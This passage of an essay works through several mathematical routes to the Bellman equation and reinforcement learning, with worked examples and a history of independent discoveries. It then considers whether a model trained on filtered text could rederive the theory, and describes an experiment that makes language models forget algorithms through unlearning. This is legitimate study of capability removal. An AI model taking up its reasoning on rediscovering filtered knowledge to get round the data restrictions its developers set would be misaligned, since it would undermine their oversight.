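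Computer-checked proofs confirm that the other steps need nothing unusual. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) derives the Bellman equation in full from a simple model of an agent collecting reward over time. *CertRL* (2020) does the same for the version with a limited number of decisions and proves that value iteration converges, and *TorchLean* (2026) proves the contraction property using a general library of mathematics. But the people who wrote these proofs already knew which equation they wanted to prove, and checking that value can be a function of the state is much easier than thinking of it.

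## Deriving it from calculus of variations and optimization

The only step in the derivation from probability that isn't routine is asking what every state is worth. Other branches of mathematics lead to that question almost automatically. Optimization theory assigns each constraint a multiplier, which measures how much the best achievable result would change if the constraint were relaxed slightly. When the constraints describe a system that changes over time, the multipliers are closely tied to the value function. A filter for sequential decision theory probably wouldn't remove this mathematics, because economists, physicists and statisticians use it for many other purposes.

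### A boat off course

Suppose a boat is 1 km off course and its pilot has two hours to bring it back. In each hour the pilot can shift the boat by some distance u, where a negative u moves it toward the course. A shift of u costs u², and being x km off course at the end of an hour costs x². If x0 is the starting distance and x1 and x2 are the distances after each hour, the pilot wants to minimize

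u0² + u1² + x1² + x2², where x1 = x0 + u0, x2 = x1 + u1 and x0 = 1

This is an ordinary constrained minimization, and students learn to solve such problems with *Lagrange multipliers*. The method multiplies each constraint by an unknown number, adds the results to the cost, and sets every derivative to zero. Here the added terms are λ1 × (x0 + u0 − x1) and λ2 × (x1 + u1 − x2), and the four derivatives give:

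- for u0: 2u0 + λ1 = 0
- for u1: 2u1 + λ2 = 0
- for x1: 2x1 + λ2 − λ1 = 0
- for x2: 2x2 − λ2 = 0

The second and fourth equations give u1 = −x2, so x2 is half of x1. The third then gives λ1 = 3 × x1, and the first gives u0 = −1.5 × x1. Since x1 = 1 + u0, x1 = 0.4. The remaining values are u0 = −0.6, u1 = −0.2, x2 = 0.2, λ1 = 1.2 and λ2 = 0.4. The total cost is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.6.

Working backward gives the same answer. With one hour left, the pilot minimizes u1² + (x1 + u1)² by covering half the distance, so u1 = −x1/2. Adding the x1² cost at the end of the first hour gives a cost from x1 onward of V(x1) = 1.5 × x1². In the first hour, the pilot therefore minimizes u0² + 1.5 × (1 + u0)², which gives u0 = −0.6 and a total cost of 0.6.

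The slope of V at x1 is 3 × x1, which at x1 = 0.4 is 1.2, the same as λ1. The multiplier on the first constraint measures how much the cost rises per unit of extra distance off course after the first hour, so an extra 10 metres of drift adds about 0.012 to the cost. Someone who knows only Lagrange multipliers can therefore compute the slope of a value function without defining one.

Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, derive this relationship for any number of steps, by direct differentiation and with Lagrange multipliers. They call the slopes *costates* and compute them backward along a path. The last costate is the slope of the final cost, and each earlier one is the slope of that step's cost plus the effect passed back from the next step. For the boat, this gives 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and then 2 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2.

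The costates can also be used to improve a bad plan. A pilot who does nothing stays 1 km off course, at a cost of 2. The costates are then 4 and 2, which are also the slopes of the cost with respect to u0 and u1. Lowering each shift by a tenth of its slope gives u0 = −0.4 and u1 = −0.2, and the cost falls to 0.72. A second round brings it to 0.616. Computing the costates applies the chain rule in the same order that programmers use to train neural networks.

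Eberhard and colleagues turned the procedure into a learning method for systems with unknown equations. Their algorithms run the system, estimate from small variations how each step depends on the previous state and action, and use those estimates in the backward recursion. In simulation, the methods swung up a pendulum and significantly outperformed existing baselines on two more complex tasks. So a developer could remove every statement of the Bellman equation from the training data and still leave a way to derive reinforcement learning.

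In the boat problem, Lagrange multipliers give a single plan, while working backward gives a rule for every position. If a gust leaves the boat 0.5 km off course after the first hour, following the old plan still shifts it by 0.2 km, and the total penalty for that shift and the final position is 0.13. Following the rule shifts it by 0.25 km and reduces the penalty to 0.125. The gap is small here because only one decision is left.

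### When time runs continuously

In the continuous version of this problem, the unknown is a curve x(t), so it belongs to the calculus of variations. The aim is to minimize the total over time of some cost L, which depends on the position x and the speed x′. If a curve is the best one, then bending it slightly in any direction must leave the total unchanged to first order. Integration by parts turns this requirement into the *Euler–Lagrange equation*:

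d/dt (slope of L with respect to x′) = slope of L with respect to x

For a boat penalized at x² + x′² per hour, the equation reduces to x″ = x. The pilot should also finish with no sideways speed, since a last-minute correction takes effort and brings no benefit. Over two hours, the best path starts toward the course at 0.96 km/h, gradually slows, and ends 0.27 km from it.

In the boat problem, the pilot controls the speed directly. A car's driver controls the acceleration, and a chemist controls the temperature of a reaction. In such cases, the speed x′ is a function f(x,u) of the state x and the control u. The equation x′ = f(x,u) is a constraint at every instant, so it needs a multiplier at every instant. Stanford's *Lecture 4* (2026), from a course on optimal control, introduces the costate as a Lagrange multiplier that is a function of time.

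The next step is to collect the terms in a function called the *Hamiltonian*:

H = cost per hour + p × f(x,u)

Here p is the costate. Setting derivatives to zero as before shows that p changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of H with respect to x, and that the slope of H with respect to u is zero. For the boat, H is x² + u² + p × u, so p′ = −2x and u = −p/2. These equations have the same structure as those from the discrete problem, λ2 − λ1 = −2 × x1 and u0 = −λ1/2.

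### What Pontryagin adds

A zero slope is the wrong test when the control has limits. Suppose a car stands 4 metres from a mark, can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second per second, and must stop on the mark as soon as possible. With position x, speed v and acceleration u, the Hamiltonian is 1 + p1 × v + p2 × u. Its slope with respect to u is p2, which doesn't depend on u, so setting the slope to zero doesn't determine how hard to accelerate.

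*Pontryagin's principle* replaces the zero-slope condition with the requirement that the best control at each instant give the smallest H of all the allowed controls. (Many textbooks flip the sign and call it the maximum principle.) In the car problem, the driver should therefore accelerate fully whenever p2 is negative and brake fully whenever it is positive. The costate equations make p1 constant and p2 a straight line in time, so p2 crosses zero at most once. The driver accelerates fully for 2 seconds, covering 2 metres, then brakes fully for 2 seconds and stops on the mark.

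The principle also covers controls that can only be on or off, for which no slope exists. A path that satisfies its conditions may still not be the best.

Sussmann and Willems argue in a 1997 article in *IEEE Control Systems* that the right notation makes this principle almost unavoidable. Hamilton rewrote the Euler–Lagrange equation using a function from which he had eliminated the speed. If he had kept the speed as a free variable u in this function, H, two known conditions would have appeared together. In the article's sign convention, the first derivative of H with respect to u is zero, and the second is zero or negative. Together these strongly suggest that H is at a maximum. A maximum can be stated without derivatives, so the next guess would be that the condition also holds when the controls are limited.

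They admit that the guess, taken literally, is false. It needs an extra multiplier on the cost, and that multiplier can be zero in some unusual problems. The rigorous proof is long. The history they recount also suggests that the step isn't easy, because Karl Weierstrass proved nearly the same condition in a notation that made it hard to see how far the result extended. Pesch's *Carathéodory on the Road to the Maximum Principle* describes how Carathéodory came close while working within the calculus of variations. A model trained on filtered text would have a better starting point than any of these mathematicians, though, since economics texts on growth and saving often use the Hamiltonian in its modern form.

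### The value function in continuous time

The Bellman equation also has a continuous version. Over a short time dt, the boat pays (x² + u²) × dt and moves by u × dt, so:

V(x,t) = min over u of [ (x² + u²) × dt + V(x + u × dt, t + dt) ]

Expanding the last term to first order, cancelling V(x,t) from both sides and dividing by dt gives the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation* for this problem:

−(slope of V in t) = min over u of [ x² + u² + (slope of V in x) × u ]

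The bracket is the Hamiltonian, with the slope of V in place of the costate. Substituting V = a(t) × x² gives a′ = a² − 1, with a = 0 at the end, so a = tanh(2 − t). From 1 km off course with two hours left, the lowest cost is tanh(2), or about 0.96. The best speed is −tanh(2 − t) × x. This formula matches the Euler–Lagrange curve and also applies from any other position.

*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation as characterizing the best behaviour across the whole state space, and Pontryagin's principle as characterizing it along a single path. This is the same division as in the two-step problem. The costate equals the slope of V wherever V has a slope.

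V sometimes has no slope at a point. Suppose a person is in a corridor with an exit at each end, and the cost is the distance to the nearer exit. The cost rises from both ends to a sharp peak at the midpoint, where it has no single slope. *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* (2022) explains how a generalized gradient, which allows a range of slopes at such a point, restores the link with the costate. The equation also needs a broader definition of a solution, because the true value function may not satisfy it at every point in the ordinary sense. A reasoner who rederived the equation by the short calculation above would get the right formula but leave a gap in the proof, which would matter little for a practical task such as steering a boat.

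### A Markov decision process as a linear program

*Linear programming* is the optimization of a linear quantity under linear constraints, and businesses use it to plan shipments, diets and factory schedules. The driver with the fuel light can be put in this form because the only non-linear part of the Bellman equation is the maximum. A number is at least as large as the maximum of several others exactly when it is at least as large as each of them. The driver's two equations therefore become four inequalities:

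- light off, drive on: V(off) ≥ 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × V(off) + 0.5 × V(on))
- light off, stop: V(off) ≥ −3 + 0.9 × V(off)
- light on, drive on: V(on) ≥ −2 + 0.9 × (0.1 × V(off) + 0.9 × V(on))
- light on, stop: V(on) ≥ −3 + 0.9 × V(off)

Any numbers that satisfy all four inequalities are at least as large as the true values, because no policy can earn more than the inequalities allow. Minimizing V(off) lowers the numbers to the true values, −9.31 and −11.38.

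Every linear program has a partner, its *dual*, with one variable for each constraint of the original. These variables are Lagrange multipliers, and *A Note on Optimization Formulations of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) derives the dual in this way for a decision-maker who cares about the average reward per step. In the driver's problem, setting the derivative for V(on) to zero gives:

uses of both actions with the light on = 0.9 × (0.5 × uses of "drive on" with the light off + 0.9 × uses of "drive on" with the light on)

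This is a conservation law. The left side counts the mornings on which the light is on, and the right side counts the ways of getting there. As *SPOT* (2025) explains, each dual variable is the expected number of times the decision-maker uses that action in that state, with later uses discounted. The dual chooses these numbers to maximize the total reward. For a driver who starts with the light off, the solution is:

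| Light | Action | Average reward | Expected discounted uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Drive on | 0 | 6.90 |
| Off | Stop for fuel | −3 | 0 |
| On | Drive on | −2 | 0 |
| On | Stop for fuel | −3 | 3.10 |

The last column gives the policy, under which the driver carries on when the light is off and stops when it is on. The total reward is 3.10 × (−3), or −9.31, the same as V(off).

In general, the probability of an action in a state is the action's share of that state's uses, a formula that *TRAM* (2024) gives explicitly. The shares matter when the problem has an extra limit, such as allowing the driver at most 2 discounted fuel stops. This limit adds a linear constraint, and the solution becomes 5.5 uses of driving on with the light off, 2.5 of driving on with the light on, and 2 of stopping. With the light on, the driver should stop 2/4.5 of the time, or 44%, and the total reward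 falls to −11.

If the driver never reaches a state, there are no uses to divide, and *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes that any action will do there because the choice doesn't change the numbers. It also shows that, in problems with a finite number of steps, a policy within some margin of the best corresponds to a solution of the linear program within the same margin, and vice versa, so an approximate solution is still useful.

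This route avoids the hardest step in the derivation from probability. A logistics planner could write the dual by counting how often each truck is in each place and requiring that arrivals match departures, without considering what any place is worth. Linear programming theory then gives a price for each place, and those prices are the value function. The planner would still need to think of using frequencies as the unknowns, which *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) credits to Manne, but counting flows is standard in shipping problems. Like value iteration, the method becomes impractical when there are too many states to list.

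### Learning from the derivative of a logarithm

The methods so far mostly assume that the decision-maker knows the transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning doesn't make this assumption, and each of its two best-known rules has a short derivation from ordinary mathematics.

The first is the *policy gradient*. Suppose a policy has an adjustable number θ, such as the probability of stopping for fuel. The expected reward J is the sum, over all possible histories, of each history's probability times its total reward. To improve the policy, the learner needs the slope of J with respect to θ. Differentiating the sum directly gives terms that are no longer weighted by probabilities, so the learner can't estimate the slope by averaging over experience.

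The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P. Replacing the derivative of P with P times the derivative of log P brings the probabilities back:

slope of J = average of [ total reward × slope of log(probability of the history) ]

The probability of a history is a product of the policy's choices and the world's transitions, so its logarithm is a sum. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the transition terms drop out because they don't depend on θ, so the learner can find the slope without knowing the transition probabilities. The paper then derives methods for training language models from the same starting point.

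Consider a single morning with the light on, so that later days don't matter. The driver stops with probability θ = 0.5. Stopping pays −3 and driving on pays −2 on average, so J is −2 − θ and its slope is −1. The learner doesn't know that and sees only samples:

- The driver stops (50%), and the estimate is −3 × 2 = −6.
- The driver drives on safely (45%), and the estimate is 0.
- The driver drives on and runs dry (5%), and the estimate is −20 × (−2) = 40.

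The average is −3 + 0 + 2 = −1, which is correct. But no single morning gives an estimate near −1. Even after 100 mornings, the typical error is about 1, as large as the slope.

### Q-learning as a running average

The other rule is *Q-learning*, which adjusts a score for each state and action. It comes from *Robbins–Monro stochastic approximation*, a technique for solving equations of the form "x equals the average of something noisy". The learner guesses x, draws one noisy sample of the right-hand side, and moves the guess slightly toward it. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the errors average out. Statisticians use the technique widely, and the usual way of training neural networks is closely related to it.

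The Bellman equation for V isn't in that form, because its maximum is outside the average. Suppose two actions each pay +1 or −1 with equal chances, so the best average is 0. A learner who tries each action once and keeps the larger result gets 0.5 on average, which is wrong however often the learner repeats it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) identifies the crucial observation, which is that working with scores for state–action pairs moves the average to the outside:

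Q(s,a) = average of [ reward + g × max over next actions of Q(next state, next action) ]

One day's experience is now a fair sample of the right-hand side. When the light is on and the driver keeps driving, the sample is −20 + 0.9 × (−9.31), or −28.4, on a bad day and 0.9 × (−11.38), or −10.2, on a good day. Bad days occur 10% of the time and good days 90%, so the samples average about −12.1, which is the true score. Applying Robbins–Monro gives the update that the driver of the borrowed car used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents Q-learning in these terms.

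Its proof that the scores converge combines the contraction property with two requirements on the step sizes. Their sum must be infinite, so that the learner can escape a bad starting guess, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies away. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) explains that the learner must therefore visit every pair of state and action infinitely often.

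### Where the guarantees stop

The convergence theorem applies to a table with a separate score for every state and action. Problems with too many states for a table need an approximation, usually a neural network, which produces all the scores from a smaller set of adjustable numbers. Changing one of these numbers changes many scores, and the guarantee no longer holds.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a two-state example of what can go wrong when values are approximated. State A leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and no reward ever arrives, so both true values are 0. The discount factor is 0.99. The approximation has one adjustable number, w, and assigns the value w to A and 2w to B, so it can represent the correct answer with w = 0.

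Starting at w = 1, the values are 1 and 2. The Bellman update gives both states 0.99 × 2, or 1.98, so the largest error falls from 2 to 1.98, as the contraction argument requires. But the approximation can't give both states the same non-zero value. The closest fit, if both states count equally, is w = 1.188, which gives values of 1.19 and 2.38 and raises the largest error to 2.38. Each further round multiplies w by 1.188, so w is above 30 after 20 rounds.

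The result depends on where the data come from. Anyone who went through this process would see A once and B from then on. If A supplies less than about 4% of the examples, the fit shrinks w toward 0 and the method works. Counting the two states equally is a simple case of *off-policy* learning, in which the data don't have the mix of states that the policy would produce. Developers often want to use off-policy learning because it lets them reuse old data or learn from somebody else's records.

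Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, use the term *deadly triad* for three features that together can make learning diverge: approximating values instead of storing them in a table, updating estimates from the learner's own estimates, and training on off-policy data. Q-learning has the last two by design, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that adding a neural network supplies the first. *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a case in which learning diverged even on the policy's own data.

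A capable reasoner could discover this danger on paper, because the two-state example needs only school algebra, but finding a remedy is harder. A common one is to compute the targets from a frozen copy of the network and update the copy only occasionally. This wouldn't help in the two-state example, where each round already fits fixed targets. It often helps on real problems, but people learned that by training networks and seeing which ones collapsed.

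Exploration has a similar gap between theorem and practice. The convergence theorem assumes that the learner visits everything, but it does not show how to do so in a reasonable time. Suppose a lock has 20 dials with two positions each and opens for only one combination, with no hint about whether any single dial is right. A learner who tries combinations at random will eventually open it, but this takes about a million attempts on average. Real problems usually contain some hints, and a good learner has to use them.

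Other gaps lie in more mundane implementation details. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared two popular policy gradient methods, TRPO and its successor PPO. Both limit how far the policy can move in one update, and PPO's distinguishing idea was a simpler way of imposing that limit. PPO usually earned more reward, but they found that most of the gain came from "code-level optimizations", such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. These appeared only in the programs or as minor details in the papers. The optimizations also changed how the methods behaved, not just their scores.

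Someone who rederived the recursion or the linear program could exactly solve small problems with known probabilities, such as stock control in one warehouse, without any of this practical knowledge. The knowledge matters for training large networks to act in complicated settings, and recovering it by experiment is slow. Each comparison takes several full training runs, because the same program can succeed or fail depending on its random starting point. Engstrom and colleagues had working code for both methods but still needed a dedicated study to find out which parts made the difference.

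## How often people derived it independently

Each derivation so far comes from someone who already knew what the answer looked like. In the past, several people who didn't know reached the recursion, or most of it, independently. But almost three centuries passed between Blaise Pascal's backward calculation of 1654 and a general theory in the 1950s.

### Pascal, Cayley and Zermelo

Mathematicians had argued since at least 1494 about how to divide the stakes when a game stops early. Pascal explained a solution to Pierre de Fermat in a letter of 29 July 1654, using the example of two gamblers who each stake 32 pistoles on a game won by the first player to reach three points. *Fermat and Pascal on Probability* gives the letter in English. Meusnier (2009), in *Fermat et les prémices d'une mathématisation du hasard*, gives the same date and lists letters on the subject until late October.

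Pascal started with the scores closest to the end. If the score is 2–1, the next point either gives the leader all 64 pistoles or makes it 2–2, in which case each player would take back 32. The leader should therefore get the average, 48. At 2–0, the next point leads to 64 or to the position worth 48, so the leader should get 56. At 1–0, the next point leads to 56 or 32, so the leader should get 44.

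Pascal's backward method uses the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. The policy is fixed because the gamblers make no decisions. Fermat had listed all the ways the game could end, which was also Pascal's first idea, but Pascal found this too laborious. He saw that the backward method applied beyond this example, and in August he called it "common to all imaginable conditions of all distributions of points".

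The English mathematician Arthur Cayley added the choice in 1875, in a puzzle for the *Educational Times*. A person draws a lottery ticket and either keeps it or draws again from the remaining tickets, up to a fixed number of draws. The last ticket drawn is the prize. In *Problems and Solutions*, Cayley solved the puzzle by defining the value of the lottery as a function of the tickets left and the number of draws allowed, and computing it from the values with one fewer draw.

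*Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) gives the expected winnings under the best strategy for tickets worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds. They are 2.50 pounds with one draw allowed, 3.17 with two, 3.54 with three and 4 with four. With two draws, someone who first draws the 2 should draw again, because the other three tickets average 2.67.

Cayley therefore had a value function, an average and a maximum, which are all the die game requires. His solution has no intermediate rewards, and he doesn't suggest that the method would work outside lotteries. It appeared among problems about determinants and cubic curves, and few people seem to have noticed it until Leo Moser revived it in 1956. *Knowing When to Stop*, published in 2009, begins its history of such problems with Cayley.

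Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess and found no argument that works backward through the game, although textbooks often credit him with one. Zermelo asked how long a player in a winning position needs to force a win, and answered that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. He argued that a player who wins after a position occurs twice could have played the winning moves the first time. Dénes Kőnig pointed out in 1927 that this didn't allow for an opponent who replies differently.

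László Kalmár closed the gap soon afterward with a rule that looks much more like a recursion. A position is winning for a player if the player can move to a winning position, or if every move the opponent can make leads to one. Kalmár used the rule to prove theorems about games with no chance events or payoff amounts. The first proof by backward induction that Schwalbe and Walker know of is in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory. The error about Zermelo shows that a count of independent discoveries can be too high, because readers who know a theory easily find it in older work.

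### Reservoirs and stockrooms

In early 1940, when France was at war and short of coal, the hydroelectric engineer Pierre Massé had to work out how much water to release from mountain reservoirs each month. He could release water to save coal immediately or keep it to save coal later, but water would be wasted if rain overfilled the reservoir. The hardest decision came at the end of summer, because about one autumn in four was dry.

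*Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization* (Klein, 2007) describes how Massé solved this. Massé realised that the answer had to be a rule that responded to each month's conditions, not a fixed schedule. The rule was to release more water as long as the next unit was worth more in the turbines than in the reservoir. Massé found its worth in the reservoir by calculating backward from a future month. This worth is the slope of a value function, the same quantity that the multipliers gave in the boat problem. Massé published a sketch in 1943, a full account in 1944 and a two-volume book in 1946.

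A separate line of work began in the United States with Abraham Wald's wartime *sequential analysis*, a method of testing goods in batches, where the inspector decides after each item whether to accept the batch, reject it or test another. In 1948 Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick developed this into a general theory of statistical decisions based on a recursion, which they published the next year.

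The economists Kenneth Arrow and Jacob Marschak spent the summer of 1950 on a navy supply project at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. With the mathematician Theodore Harris, they studied the two-mark rule that warehouse managers use to reorder stock. In *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951), they derived the best two marks when demand is uncertain. They took the form of the rule from business practice, wrote a recursion for its expected cost, and chose the marks that minimized it. They did not solve a numerical example. Herbert Scarf proved only in 1960 that the best rule has this form under certain assumptions about costs.

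In 1949, during Richard Bellman's second summer as a consultant at RAND, his colleague Ed Paxson suggested that he work on multistage decisions. Dreyfus reprints Bellman's account in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*. Bellman kept using the same technique to derive an equation for each new problem, and eventually named the technique the principle of optimality. He first published on dynamic programming in 1952, according to MacTutor's *Richard Ernest Bellman*.

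The memoir is less reliable on dates. Bellman recalls choosing the name "dynamic programming" in autumn 1950 to avoid alarming Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research", but Wilson did not take office until January 1953.

Three other pieces of work date from the same years. In Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games (1953), two players' moves together determine the probabilities of the next state, and with only one player such a game is a Markov decision process. Rufus Isaacs's RAND reports from the early 1950s on games of pursuit, such as a missile chasing an aircraft, used a principle very like Bellman's. In 1956, Lev Pontryagin's group in Moscow announced Pontryagin's maximum principle.

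| Who | When | Problem | Links to the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Massé | 1940, published 1943–46 | Reservoirs | Did not know Wald's work in 1944 |
| Wald | Second World War | Testing batches | No known debt to Massé |
| Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick | 1948, published 1949 | Statistical decisions | Built on Wald |
| Arrow, Harris and Marschak | 1950, published 1951 | Inventories | Built on Wald, had not seen Massé's work |
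| Bellman | From 1949, published from 1952 | Decisions with many stages | Drew on Wald and both Arrow papers |
| Isaacs | Early 1950s | Pursuit games | Bellman's colleague at RAND |
| Shapley | 1953 | Games with changing states | Had worked at RAND |
| Pontryagin's group | 1956 | Fastest control | Worked in Moscow, from a different starting point |

The eight rows represent far fewer than eight independent discoveries. Massé and Wald each started a separate line of work, and Pontryagin's group reached a related but different result. Arrow and Marschak met Massé at a conference in Paris in May 1952 and compared methods with him. Massé had a predecessor in Pascal, whose recursive technique Klein lists among the tools Massé brought from his French engineering education.

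Bellman's own contribution was to see how general the method was. Arrow credited him with this in a 1957 address, adding that much earlier reasoning about capital had used the principle without stating it.

### Shortest paths, sequences and noisy signals

The recursion that game software uses to steer a character around obstacles also gives the shortest route between towns. Schrijver (2012), in *On the History of the Shortest Path Problem*, shows how many people found ways of calculating distances with this recursion within a few years:

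- Alfonso Shimbel, who was interested in networks of nerve cells, presented a method in April 1954 that repeatedly combines tables of distances.
- Lester Ford described a looser version in a RAND report of August 1956. A book on transport economics from the same year printed the equation itself.
- Edward Moore, of Bell Laboratories, presented a method in April 1957.
- Bellman published the same method as Shimbel in 1958, with a footnote saying that Max Woodbury and George Dantzig had already found it "from first principles".

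Dantzig also mentioned proposals that David Gale and Delbert Fulkerson had made in conversation. Ford, Bellman, Dantzig and Fulkerson all worked at RAND, so their versions are weaker evidence of independent derivation than Shimbel's and Moore's. Moore's work began after a visitor asked why a maze-solving machine that Claude Shannon had built didn't always find the shortest path. Shannon and Moore each looked for a way to make it do so. Nobody suggested using the results for telephone calls and transport until months later.

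Schrijver suggests that mathematicians came to the shortest-path problem late because it is elementary and fairly easy. But people with practical routing problems did not find it easy, and in 1956 one researcher was still proposing a rule of thumb for sending trucks through traffic. Moore thought such people kept using trial and error because timetables, safety rules and costs hid the problem's simple structure.

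In 1969, the engineers who built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, needed each computer in the network to find the fastest route to every other. Walden, who was on the team, recalls in *The Bellman-Ford Algorithm and “Distributed Bellman-Ford”* that they made up their method under time pressure, without much of a literature search. Each computer repeatedly told its neighbours its estimated distances, and each neighbour added the delay on its own link and kept the smallest total. Proof that this method works came years later. Walden, who admits to bias, considers taking the minimum so basic that it follows from first principles.

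The work on comparing sequences is weaker evidence of independent discovery, because dynamic programming was already in textbooks and anyone who starts from the general method only has to choose the state. Taras Vintsyuk aligned speech recordings in 1968, Saul Needleman and Christian Wunsch aligned proteins in 1970, and Robert Wagner and Michael Fischer aligned strings of characters in 1974. Vintsyuk's paper has "dynamic programming" in its title.

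Andrew Viterbi's decoding algorithm is a better example of independent derivation. He published it in 1967 as part of a proof about error rates in communication, and Jim Omura pointed out two years later that it was dynamic programming.

### Why it took so long

By a cautious count, people independently reached a recursion with a choice in it by five routes, through Cayley's lottery, Massé's reservoirs, Wald's tests, Shimbel's networks and Moore's mazes. The derivation was often quick. Arrow and Marschak went from a navy supply problem to a recursion in about a summer, though Wald's example helped them. The ARPANET team derived one as part of a larger engineering job. This suggests the step is short for someone who has the mathematics and a suitable problem.

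The long gap after Pascal suggests that something else was scarce. Mathematics was part of it, since Massé relied on the theory of Markov chains, which dates from the early twentieth century, and on results published in 1937 and 1938. But Cayley's lottery problem required only averages, so Pascal could have solved it in 1654 if anyone had posed it.

Suitable problems and people willing to pay for answers were probably scarcer. Massé, Wald, Arrow and Bellman all worked on problems that came from a war or preparing for one. Klein points out that their clients had to ration, under uncertainty, goods with no market price, and wanted a rule that staff could follow. Businesses had used the two-mark stock rule for decades, but the formulas in their handbooks assumed demand was known.

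Computers seem to have mattered more for developing the method than for discovering it. Massé used graphs, and Pascal and Cayley worked by hand. Bellman, however, says that inventing algorithms was "not very interesting" before computers, and that their arrival was a large part of the motive for using dynamic programming to get numerical answers. In 1958 an IBM 704 still took about three hours to find the shortest paths in a network of 265 points.

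Even people who knew the special cases were slow to find the general idea. Bellman had already developed dynamic programming for decisions under uncertainty when he, Irving Glicksberg and Oliver Gross tried to solve control problems with the calculus of variations. He filled hundreds of pages with calculations before concluding that each small change in a problem needed a new trick. It took him several more years to see that dynamic programming also applied to control. Bellman wrote that he should have seen this, but he had not realized that the solution should be a policy.

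Reinforcement learning took longer still. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published their averaging technique in 1951, and Bellman's equation was in print a few years later. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, already adjusted its score for a position toward the scores of later positions. But Christopher Watkins didn't combine these ideas into Q-learning until 1989. The derivation takes a page, so its length is a poor guide to how long it takes someone to think of it.

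### The attempts that left no record

People reached the recursion by five routes, which may have taken six serious attempts or five thousand. Those who failed rarely published, so the historical record can't be used to estimate how likely an attempt was to succeed.

Some failed attempts are recorded. Several Italian mathematicians published wrong or incomplete answers to the gamblers' problem in the 160 years before Pascal. The Chevalier de Méré, the gambler who brought it to Pascal, never found the right way to divide the stakes. We know of Bellman's hundreds of pages on the calculus of variations from a remark in a memoir, and only because he later became famous.

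The record also omits successes. We know of Woodbury and Dantzig's method from a footnote and of Gale and Fulkerson's from a mention of conversations, and Walden regrets that the ARPANET team never published its method in a theoretical journal. Work in less-read journals can go unnoticed for years. Bernard Roy published a method in Paris in 1959 for finding which points in a network can reach which others. Stephen Warshall published the same method in an American journal three years later, and his paper became much better known. Massé's papers were similarly overlooked by English-speaking economists. Because the record omits both failures and successes, the count can't be turned into a success rate.

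### What a filtered model would have and lack

A model trained on filtered text would still have most of what was scarce in these cases. After a name or concept filter, its training data would still cover probability, Markov chains and optimization, none of which Pascal had in a developed form. The model can also write and run programs if its developer allows it. A user can supply both the problem and a reason to solve it in one sentence, such as a request to schedule water releases from a reservoir.

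A model without the theory might not recognise that such a problem needs a new method. Asked to schedule a reservoir, it could use a rule of thumb, as the truckers did, or apply a familiar tool for too long, as Bellman did. But it wouldn't need Bellman's general theory to succeed. Cayley solved the lottery without a general theory, and a model that found a new recursion for each task would plan about as well on those tasks as one that knew what they had in common.

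The historical cases are also an imperfect guide to what a closure filter would do. Such a filter would remove solved examples of working backward, including Pascal's letter and Cayley's lottery. Massé had learned Pascal's technique, so his success with reservoirs shows what a person can do after seeing such an example. Pascal is the better comparison for a model that hasn't seen one. He seems to have solved the problem within months of hearing it, but he was also one of the best mathematicians of the century.

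A low success rate would matter less for a model than for a person, because a user can run a model many times. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of finding the recursion, 500 attempts would find it at least once more than 99% of the time. Candidates are easy to check on a problem as small as the three-roll die game, because a short program can try every possible rule and compare the best with the recursion's answer. A model that has only one chance to think of the method, unprompted and in the middle of another task, doesn't have this advantage.

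## What AI models have rederived

Nobody seems to have trained a capable model without sequential decision theory and then asked it to derive the theory. The closest experiment is in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, by Jian Zhao, Haoren Luo and colleagues, which makes trained models forget 20 classic algorithms, one at a time. At least four of these are dynamic programming algorithms. The experiment implements a version of the test Yang proposed.

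### Forgetting one algorithm at a time

Training a new model without each algorithm would have cost too much, so the team used unlearning on three open-weight models. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct each have 4 billion parameters, but only the Thinking version writes out long reasoning before it answers. Gemma-4-12B has 12 billion parameters and also reasons at length.

The team took about 3,000 questions that mention the algorithm, replaced its name with a random string, and collected the model's confused replies. They then restored the real name and fine-tuned the model on these questions and replies, which taught it to answer "I don't know" in its own style.

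The model then went through reinforcement learning, in which it repeatedly answered 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm. A second language model gave each answer one point if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and zero otherwise. The team started every reply with the words "Okay, I remember it" so that the model couldn't earn the point just by opening with a refusal. The model also trained on about 20,000 ordinary coding and mathematics examples to protect its other abilities.

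On a test of about 50 questions per algorithm, an average of 90% to 96% of the models' answers revealed nothing about the algorithm. The models mostly kept their general ability, although Gemma's score on a mathematics contest fell from 82% to 68%.

The team then gave each model programming problems that the forgotten algorithm solves, with a time limit too tight for the usual slower methods. They told the model to invent a method instead of adapting an old one. The model could run code and had up to 20 rounds to find a solution. After each failed submission, a copy of the model explained what had gone wrong without giving the answer. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm.

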